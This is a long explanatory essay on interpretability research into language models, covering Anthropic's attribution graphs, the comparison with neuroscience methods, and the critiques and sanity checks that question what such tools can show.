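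Some of the discoveries were also unexpected. The team found that Claude declines to answer questions by default, rather than only when something marks a question as too hard. Features that represent being unable to answer are active whenever the model is acting as an assistant, unless a familiar name switches them off. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default, so Claude answers. An invented name, Michael Batkin, leaves the default in place, and Claude says it doesn't know. If this account is right, switching on the "known answer" features for Batkin should make Claude invent an answer. When the researchers did this, Claude quite consistently said that Batkin plays chess.

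The same account suggests that some ordinary hallucinations arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model has no facts about it. The model's rhyming poems also surprised the researchers, who had set out to show that it does not plan and found evidence that it does. Surprise alone is poor evidence, since a flawed tool can also produce surprising results. The Batkin result is stronger evidence because the researchers could intervene and see whether the model behaved as their description implied.

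### Borrowed methods, easier conditions

Neuroscientists have two classic ways of testing what a part of the brain does. They can destroy or silence it and see which abilities suffer (lasting damage is called a *lesion*). Or they can stimulate it with an electrode, a magnetic pulse or, in optogenetics, light that switches genetically altered neurons on or off. Both methods have counterparts in artificial neural networks, where they are far easier to carry out. Olah, who disclaims any real knowledge of neuroscience, lists the advantages of studying networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He can record every neuron in a network while it processes millions of inputs. The recordings contain no noise, the neurons don't tire, and he can return later to exactly the same neurons, unchanged. Neuroscientists work hard to map which neurons in a brain connect to which, and even a complete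 map would not give the strength of the connections, which researchers can read directly in a network.

"Zoom In" combines borrowed methods with new ones in its seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Three use standard methods from research on animal vision: looking at the natural images that excite the neuron, showing it artificial curves, and rotating an image to see when the response fades. Three more depend on reading the network's weights, which nobody can do in an animal. Neuroscientists also pointed out weaknesses in the team's methods. In 2019, Brian Wandell, who studies human vision, pressed the team over not using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a single property such as angle.

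Two of the advantages on Olah's list have shrunk since he wrote it. One was the small number of distinct neurons. He put the human primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early layers of InceptionV1 at about a thousand, few enough for people to study each one. The replacement model that Anthropic built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The other advantage was that everyone could study the same network. InceptionV1 was public, and Olah could recognise particular neurons in pictures that a colleague elsewhere had posted online, whereas only Anthropic can examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) partly made up for this by releasing Anthropic's software for drawing attribution graphs of models with public weights. Outsiders can use the method on those models but cannot repeat the original experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

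Some neuroscientists would also use this easy access to artificial networks to test their own methods. Grace Lindsay's *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes such tests because neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their common tools quickly find what they are looking for. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had already tried such tools on a microprocessor, with discouraging results. This is also a concern for anyone who borrows the tools to study AI models, since perfect access makes an experiment cleaner but does not fix a weak method of inference.

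At Cosyne, Olah asked for help studying language models on the grounds that they are easier to study than brains. If researchers cannot understand the models, he argued, they probably cannot understand the brain either. The blogger agreed but thought Olah had misjudged his audience, many of whom want to know about brains and animals in particular. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke describe a more even exchange, in which both fields have to work out what a network represents, though this is much harder for the brain.

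### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The Dallas experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, uses all of these methods on one short prompt. The model would answer "Austin" whether it worked out the state first or had memorised a similar sentence, so the answer alone does not show which it did.

The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed for the prompt is a kind of wiring diagram with two main branches. In one, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features. In the other, the features for the word "capital" activate a group called "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name some capital city. The branches meet at "say Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses both branches, as a memorised shortcut would.

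The labels are rougher than they look in the diagram. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question. "Wiring diagram" is also a loose name for the attribution graph, which shows only the connections in the replacement model that mattered for one prompt. A wiring diagram of a brain would show all its connections, whatever the animal was doing. The equivalent in a model is the full set of weights.

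The two branches imply that damage to one should leave the other largely intact. To test this, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model. This is harsher than a lesion, which would reduce a feature's strength to zero. The researchers instead set it to a negative multiple of its original value, so they might have set a feature with a strength of 3 to −3 or lower.

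Inhibiting the features for "Dallas" weakened those for "Texas" but hardly affected those for "say a capital", so the model named other states' capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened those for "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed those for "Texas". Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and value it because a single lesion that impairs one ability might only show that the ability is fragile. Inhibiting "say a capital" directly made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

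These tests show that the model's answer depends on the "Texas" features, but not that those features carry the information "Texas". To test that, the team inhibited them and stimulated "California" features instead, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento", matching the new state. The team found the "California" features in the graph for the Oakland prompt, which had the same shape as the Dallas graph but with "California" in place of "Texas".

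Nothing in the Dallas prompt mentions California or Oakland. Sacramento is the answer we would expect from a model that looks up the capital of whichever state is represented at that point, but not from one that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. When the team swapped in places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the replacement's features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling states.

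The swap shows that the model can use the intermediate step, and the lesions show that it normally does. The model also uses the shortcut, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reasoning coexist. Critics dispute how much such interventions can prove in general. Still, the experiment is hard to fault as a demonstration of the borrowed methods. It was also better controlled than any neuroscientist's experiment on a brain could be, because every test started from exactly the same state of the same model.

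### Which parts of the comparison hold

Hesse's categories separate what the biologists of language models have established from what they hope for.

| | Organisms | Language models | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the mechanisms | Evolution, with no designer | Training, inside an architecture that people designed | Positive, apart from the architecture |
| Tests by silencing and stimulating parts | Possible but crude | Possible and exact | Positive |
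| Recurring patterns of connection | Common | Found in vision models and in the Dallas graph | Positive |
| Access to the internal parts | Partial and noisy | Every number readable | Negative |
| Repeating an experiment | On a changed or different individual | On an identical copy | Negative |
| Basic unit | The cell, which is well defined | Perhaps the feature, which is not | Neutral |
| Same parts in different individuals | Established | Shown for a few simple vision features | Neutral |

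Unusually for an analogy, most of the differences between models and organisms help the researcher. Researchers can read a model's weights, which makes it a much better subject for experiment than an animal. When a physicist compares gas molecules to billiard balls, by contrast, the molecules' lack of colour makes no difference.

Biologists can speak of "the cell" across all of life because every cell comes from an earlier cell, in a line that goes back to common ancestors. Features have no such ancestry, because they form anew each time somebody trains a network from scratch. In this respect they are less like cells than like crystals, which Theodor Schwann mistakenly thought cells resembled in how they form. If the same features do appear in different models, the cause must be something like convergent evolution, with similar data and objectives producing similar features.

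There is some evidence that they do. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2026 that researchers argue that models, even vision models and language models, may be converging on a single way to represent the world as they grow more powerful. Olah and colleagues had already explained why overall similarity doesn't prove that models share features. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs respond to many of the same pictures, so two networks could look alike while containing different features. To prove it, researchers would have to find the same features in several models, and then the same connections between them.

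In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Its work now depends less on whether models have such components. Biologists also work at many levels, and those who study animal behaviour seldom need to mention cells. But cell biologists had cells to start from, whereas the team, after several years of searching with much better instruments, has not yet shown that a language model is made of anything comparable.

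## The case against borrowing from biology and neuroscience

Critics of these comparisons make two arguments, which are easy to confuse but need separate answers. The first is that the techniques of biologists and neuroscientists can fail to explain a system even when researchers can see and change every part of it. The second is that researchers who use a name such as "memory" or "repair" can end up assuming what they ought to show.

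### A broken radio

Two papers about ordinary electronics give reasons to doubt that seeing every simulated neuron, connection and response in a network would let researchers work out how the whole thing operates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, written for general readers, sets out the intuition that it would.

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. About 10,000 papers on it were coming out each year, and he had the impression that the more facts his field collected, the less it understood. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he looked for the reason by imagining his colleagues working on a problem with a known solution, a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

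Biologists trying to fix a radio would buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One would discover that the music stops without the aerial and name it the Most Important Component. A rival would find a graphite part that some radios need instead and name it the Really Important Component. The two would argue until a third researcher found the switch that sets which of these parts the radio uses. The resulting catalogue would help if a part had burnt out, because a burnt part looks different from a good one. It would not help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections would show this.

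Lazebnik blamed the language. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a page and connect it to everything else with two-way arrows. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the value of each part, so another engineer can calculate from it. (His own radio stayed broken, partly for want of its diagram.)

Attribution graphs meet this standard fairly well, because their arrows have directions and numerical values. The published versions meet it less well, because they show half a dozen labelled boxes, which aren't enough to calculate the model's answer.

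### Three video games as behaviours

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied Lazebnik's idea to a real machine in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). Their organism was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and reconstructed 3,510 transistors with all their connections. A simulation built from this reconstruction gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

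The chip is useful because engineers agree on what an explanation of it looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the numbers in its registers, which are small stores that hold one number each. An arithmetic unit does the sums using adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this description.

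Three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, served as the chip's equivalent of an animal's behaviours. The simulated chip started each game and ran it for ten seconds without a player.

In the lesion study, the researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Lesion studies are usually interpreted in a way that suggests some of those 186 might be "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. Each helps to carry out a simple function, such as addition, that only one game happened to need while starting up.

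They then looked for tuning, treating each switch from off to on as a neuron's spike. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. The paper plots five of them, and none directly helps set that brightness. The transistors' activity and the brightness probably both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

Correlations between the chip's transistors closely resembled those between neurons in a brain. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often hope to use it to learn how the neurons interact. In the chip, it came from very simple interactions and did not reveal what the chip was computing. Average activity across a region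 of the chip also had rhythms, as brain recordings do, but these were by-products.

Some analyses produced correct findings. One tested whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall. Another analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. This method found variables that matter, but knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain what the chip does at each tick.

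Researchers use similar methods on language models. Switching off a feature is the equivalent of making a lesion, and labelling a feature by the texts that activate it most is much like plotting a tuning curve. Researchers also train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property such as grammatical number from an activation. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe is essentially the same technique as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists apply to brain scans.

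### How far the chip result carries over

Jonas and Kording say they tested the "naïve use" of these methods. They say it would have helped to have an experiment that isolates a single computation, analyses that look for a hierarchy of parts, and a better theory. If they had known that processors contain adders, for example, they could have searched for adders. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene regulation in single cells, reads the study as a call for new techniques and recommends that biologists combine large-scale measurements with equally large-scale perturbations.

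Researchers who study language models already have some of what the chip study lacked. They choose the prompt, so they can examine how a model adds 36 and 59 instead of watching a whole game start up. Their interventions can also be more specific. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones, they could predict which city the model should name. The equivalent on the chip would be to change a 3 to a 5 in one register while the chip is adding 4 to it, and see the result change from 7 to 9. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" can't be tested this way, because it gives no basis for predicting what the chip should do instead when someone changes the transistor.

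But an experimenter has to know about registers before overwriting one. Sparse autoencoders produce candidates for the equivalent parts of a language model, but no engineer can confirm that they are the right ones. Jonas and Kording advise trying a method first on a system that people already understand. The 2026 work on unfaithful circuits tried a cross-layer transcoder on a toy model with a known mechanism, and the transcoder got the right answers by the wrong steps. This result is more worrying for attribution graphs than anything in the chip study because cross-layer transcoders are used to produce those graphs.

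A more recent criticism accepts the interventions but questions what people infer from them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance, meaning that changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the part does. In their example, if researchers suddenly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, its singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird soon recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits further along, which makes the region look more necessary to song than it is.

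Work on mice shows a better approach. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a motor area show activity that predicts it. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. Neither result would have settled much alone, but together they indicate that each side can maintain the preparation for the movement and restore it in the other.

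Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what operation they think a part performs and to predict which quantities should change, and when, and which should stay the same. The double dissociation in the Dallas experiments partly met this standard.

These criticisms are compatible with continuing to borrow from neuroscience. Neuroscientists once offered cells that respond to faces as an explanation of how the brain recognises faces, and took decades to break that question into better ones. Hu and colleagues find that research on vision networks then followed "a remarkably similar historical path". They argue that the field adopted neuroscience's techniques well before it adopted neuroscientists' doubts about them, and that it should now adopt the doubts too. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), on the use of AI models in brain science, warns that a model can predict data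 from brains without sharing their mechanisms, but it also describes interpretability research as beginning to reveal the structure that prediction alone leaves hidden.

### Wishful mnemonics

The argument that names can mislead came from inside AI research. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized his field's use of *wishful mnemonics*. A programmer calls a routine UNDERSTAND because he hopes it will understand something, and he soon believes that it does because of the name. McDermott suggested calling the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anybody that it understood anything.

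His best example is the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes his complaint that the name had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". It also quotes his suggested replacement, Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher, which describes the program's procedure rather than its makers' ambitions.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a more recent version of this argument. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she traces overconfident predictions about AI to a few common fallacies, one of which concerns the names people give to what programs do. A workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), gives her example of a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally say that the program is "reading", and then assume without checking that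 it does something close to what a human reader does.

In November 2024 Mitchell published an essay in *Science*, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, which considers people other than programmers. The education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises it in NEPC's *AI … Minding Our Language*. Mitchell criticises what she calls "AI-as-mind" metaphors, including "neural network", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence". Selwyn connects such language with decisions to replace human counsellors with chatbots and with legal debates over the rights of robots. He offers no measurements, and an organisation might replace its counsellors to save money regardless of what the software was called.

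Critics have continued to make this case in 2026. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that anthropomorphic terms in policy can shift responsibility away from the companies that develop and deploy a system, and recommends more operational language. In *The Metaphor is the Message*, Brake criticizes Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" and asks why Amodei didn't write "collection". "Country" suggests a government and citizens, and nothing in the technology corresponds to them.

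Labeling a feature is less risky than naming a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott's programmer chose that name before the program had done anything. A researcher who labels a feature "Texas" has at least looked at what activates it, and may have switched it off to see what happens, so the label is a hypothesis with some evidence behind it. Naming a process is riskier than labeling a feature, because the name can imply a purpose and a history that nobody has looked for.

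In her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, Mitchell herself recommended that AI researchers borrow experimental methods from developmental and comparative psychology. Researchers in those fields have long had to test the minds of babies and animals, who cannot explain themselves.

### One result in two vocabularies

A finding that Hu and colleagues set beside the songbirds shows how much depends on the choice of words. An attention layer contains several *heads*, each of which moves its own information between tokens. When researchers disable one, later parts of the model partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from one input to another. Researchers call this "self-repair". In biological words, the result might read:

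> Researchers lesioned one region of the model. Other regions took over some of the lost function, and the model partly recovered, much as a brain can after an injury.

In computational words:

Researchers set the output of one attention head to zero. The score of the correct next token fell by less than the head had been adding to it, because removing the head's output also changed the outputs of later parts of the model. The size of the effect varied between prompts.

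The biological version is shorter and easier to remember, but it suggests several things that nobody observed. "Recovered" implies a period of illness. The finch does go through one, singing badly for a while before it sings well again. But the model's weights stay fixed throughout the test, so nothing in it is repaired. The compensation appears within the same pass through the network that the researchers disturbed, and it disappears when they switch the head back on.

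Some of the compensation for a removed head can come from division alone. Many models rescale an activation to a standard length before they use it to score the possible next tokens. In an invented example, the final activation has a component of 16 in the direction of the correct token and a component of 12 at right angles to it. Its length is √(16² + 12²) = 20, so the rescaled score is 16/20, or 0.8. One head supplies 7 of the 16, so removing it leaves components of 9 and 12. If the model still divided by 20, the score would drop to 0.45. But the length is now 15, so the score is 9/15, or 0.6. The drop is 0.2 instead of 0.35, which is more than two-fifths smaller, although every other head and neuron does exactly what it did before.

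A reader could accept the computational description and still miss why the effect matters, which is that it makes a head look less important than it is. Biologists know this kind of mistake well, and a comparison with lesions brings it to mind. The comparison also shows a difference, since suddenly silencing part of the finch's brain made that part look more important than it is. A further experiment suggested by the comparison is to delete the head permanently, continue training, and see what the model does. That would be a much closer match to the bird that recovers.

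Biological terms are more useful than computational ones for thinking of new experiments, but riskier for reporting results. A writer could keep the songbird comparison and drop the word "repair", which suggests purpose. Even "compensate", which Hu and colleagues use, faintly suggests it.

### Plain words and hidden structure

The computational version also contains a metaphor, "attention". Making Science Public's *Metaphors in AI and genomics going beyond blueprints and parrots* (2026) points out that learning, memory, attention and training are all metaphors, now so familiar as technical terms that they are hardly noticed. Critics of the laboratories also find such metaphors hard to avoid. Jorion, on his blog, objects to Anthropic's use of popular psychology to explain its models, but then attributes the models' apparent intelligence to thinking much as people do, since, he says, both rely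 on neural networks.

People who use a deflating name for a language model can also be assuming their conclusion. A February 2026 episode of the podcast Many Minds, with Mitchell as the guest, mentions "autocomplete on steroids" alongside the grander metaphors. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects to similar descriptions, such as "pattern matcher" and "look-up table". Since nobody knows what abilities can arise from training on next-token prediction, its author urges caution about declaring that something must or cannot happen inside a language model. In the Dallas result, for example, "it predicts the next token" was a true description of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it didn't reveal the intermediate step through Texas.

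The chip study is evidence against the idea that the plainest description is the best. Jonas and Kording began with a complete list of transistors and connections, which contains no metaphors, but their methods failed to recover the level of description at which engineers talk about registers, adders and memory. The word "memory" is borrowed from human minds, but it misleads nobody about a microprocessor, because an engineer can state exactly how the memory's output depends on what was stored in it. McDermott would not have objected to a name backed by that kind of precision. Nobody can yet give such a statement for most of the parts that researchers have named in language models.

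## Whether an "AI microscope" shows what is really there

An optical microscope forms an image from the specimen's own light, whereas Anthropic's "AI microscope" produces an attribution graph that researchers compute from a replacement model, an imperfect copy of part of the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they write that a graph alone cannot support certain conclusions about the model. Each of the several steps between the model and a published diagram can introduce errors.

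### From the model to the diagram

Researchers first train a copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%, against 11.5% for the best copy of their small test model. Even a copy with a low error can produce the right numbers in a different way from the original. The team calls the extent to which the copy works as the original does *mechanistic faithfulness*, and measures it by disturbing both and comparing the effects.

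The team hoped that making the copy match the original at every layer, not only in its final answer, would keep it faithful. According to a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, this would probably work for sorting algorithms, because two programs with the same memory contents after every step are likely to be the same program. But the note describes transcoders that diverge from the original mechanism anyway. Its example is a very simple model that computes the absolute value of a number with two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative.

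An invented example shows how a cross-layer transcoder could misrepresent the model's computation on the Dallas prompt. Suppose the model's first layer computes "Texas", its second layer uses that to compute "Austin", and each layer adds a vector of length 1. A faithful copy needs two features, and the sparsity penalty is based on their total length, which is 2. But a cross-layer feature can write to later layers as well as its own, so one "Dallas" feature in the first layer could produce both outputs. Its combined vector has a length of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is about 30% lower, so training favours the copy that skips a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this effect of common sparsity penalties in its toy model.

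This error hides steps but doesn't invent them, so it gives little reason to doubt the path through "Texas" in the real Dallas graph. The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more suspect, because a copy that merged two steps would produce such a shortcut.

The copy also leaves out how the model directs its attention. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph links this to the earlier "Sally". But the graph doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

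People then label the features, mostly from the texts that activate them. The labels tend to be too broad. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but the team found no feature that was. A label can also cover only part of what a feature does. One feature that the team grouped under Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

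Pruning makes a graph readable by discarding information. In one graph for an invented acronym, mild pruning left 236 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.87. A score of 1 would mean that features accounted for all the important inputs. The default setting left 55 nodes, with a score of 0.70, and harsh pruning left 27, with a score of 0.58. No single setting is correct, and a reader who sees only the final diagram can't tell what milder pruning would have kept.

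Researchers group the surviving features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that would reduce the manual work. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a Google model that reads images as well as text, human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph.

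### What an intervention can confirm

Interventions are the main safeguard against all these errors because researchers perform them on the original model. But part of what researchers measure is bound to agree with the graph.

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so the researchers must choose a range of layers in which to change it. Within that range they hold the model's activations at the altered values, so the change can't set off further changes until after the last layer of the range. In the earlier example, an arrow with the value 1.5 led from a "Texas" feature with a strength of 3 to "say Austin". If the researchers change the strength to −3, the contribution becomes −1.5, and the input to "say Austin" falls by 3. When "say Austin" lies inside the range, this fall follows arithmetically from the weights that produced the arrow. It would occur even if the arrow corresponded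 to nothing the model does when it runs normally.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and call such confirmations trivial. Effects beyond the range are a real test, because a prediction can fail if mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the predicted effect, or if a chain of several arrows doesn't exist in the original model. The team relies most on changes in the model's actual output, which the problem of trivial confirmation doesn't affect. The main Dallas results meet that standard, since nothing in the method guarantees that a model with "California" features in place of "Texas" ones will answer "Sacramento".

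Other choices make the interventions look more successful. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Researchers can also be tempted to explain whatever result they get. When the team suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The team warned readers to take "such numerology" with a grain of salt.

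The team also tested the graphs more systematically by comparing how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph with how much the second changed when the researchers removed the first from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked every effect correctly. The researchers also disturbed the copy and the original in the same way. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries did worse on this test, although they did better on reconstruction. The graphs are therefore fairly reliable for short chains of influence but not for long ones.

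### Chosen successes

Lindsey and colleagues chose their published cases from the quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. They also avoided prompts where attention is central to the computation, because the graphs are of little use there.

How much this selection matters depends on when it happened. If the researchers chose a case because its graph was easy to interpret, and only then intervened, the intervention was still a fair test of that interpretation. But if they also dropped cases whose interventions failed, the published successes would be much weaker evidence. The team writes that it tried to run its validation experiments only after choosing the cases, which is a reasonable precaution, but a count of the cases that later failed would be better.

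### The dead salmon

Brain imaging had a similar problem with plausible results. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the standard analysis found areas of the fish's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations.

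The cause was the number of tests. A brain scan is divided into many small volumes, called voxels, and the software tests each one separately. If there are 50,000 voxels and each has a one-in-a-thousand probability of passing the threshold by chance alone, a researcher should expect about 50 false positives, whether the subject is dead or alive. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests rises.

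*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an equivalent experiment on a language model. The researchers replaced all the settings of BERT, an older Google model, with random numbers and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in these activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, even though the randomized model had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove this result, as it did for the salmon.

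The correction doesn't help with a harder case, in which the team trained probes to predict sentiment from the activations of the real BERT. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. But when the team trained the same kind of probe on 100 random versions of the model, it couldn't statistically distinguish the real BERT from the random ones at any layer. A random network still receives different words for a good review and a bad one, and its activations preserve that difference in scrambled form. The probe was using information already in the text, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for something the model had computed.

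The same comparison can also support a finding. The team used Pythia-160m, a small open model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The list of numbers the model starts with for each token already predicted about 45% of the variation. After those numbers passed through random layers, they predicted only about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The model therefore adds to its representation of geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

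### Features from a model that has learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to sparse autoencoders. It compares trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. One version kept the trained list of numbers for each token and randomised the rest, while another randomised everything. As a further control, the researchers gave the trained model meaningless input by assigning each token new random numbers every time it appeared.

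The researchers trained an autoencoder on 100 million tokens for each layer they studied and sampled 100 features from it. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, descriptions of features from the versions with random weights did about as well as those from the trained version, while the control with meaningless input scored near chance. In the smallest models the trained version did better, in line with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model.

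The features themselves differed, however. Those from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, such as a particular word. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a feature can score well because its description is accurate, yet reveal nothing about what the model learned. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

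Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the design. They kept the trained model and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at random. In another, they randomly fixed which texts would activate each feature. In the third, each direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these versions scored nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders.

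| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "partly random" versions had more room to learn than that label may suggest. The one with limited movement could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees, which allows a great deal of adjustment in a space with thousands of dimensions.

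Their other experiment avoids this complication because they invented the features themselves and so knew the right answer. They mixed 3,200 features, about 20 at a time, into lists of 100 numbers and tested whether four kinds of autoencoder could recover them. When all the features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none, even though those three kinds' reconstructions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the autoencoders found the common ones but missed the rare ones, so the best kind recovered 43% of the features and the rest between 7% and 9%.

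A random transformer doesn't answer "Austin" to the Dallas prompt, so the "Sacramento" result can't be the simplest kind of dead salmon artifact, one that a random model would also produce. But if a partly random autoencoder supports targeted edits as well as a trained one, a successful edit doesn't show that the autoencoder's features are the model's own units. The swap is still good evidence for the intermediate step, but it remains open whether "Texas" is one part of the model, as a cell is one part of an animal.

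### Many circuits for one behaviour

A microscope image also suggests that there is one structure to see. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual standards of evidence lead to a single explanation. It used networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of candidate explanations.

Their main example computes XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical step that fitted its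 activations, and found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the steps of each one, even when the researchers swapped in values from other inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to neurons.

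The problem got worse in larger networks. The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This is mildly encouraging, because a language model does many things with the same neurons. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ from their toy networks, but they want anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

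*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains one cause with an even smaller example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The output stays correct if a researcher deletes either neuron, so each one alone seems to explain the network. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only B fails to predict. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation with only A, so the researcher learns that the network uses both.

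Better interventions can therefore reduce the number of explanations, but nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the routes in a large model, where some routes may matter only for certain prompts. Until researchers can separate them, an honest report would list all the explanations that fit. Lindsey and colleagues did something like this when they reported both routes from "Dallas" to "Austin".

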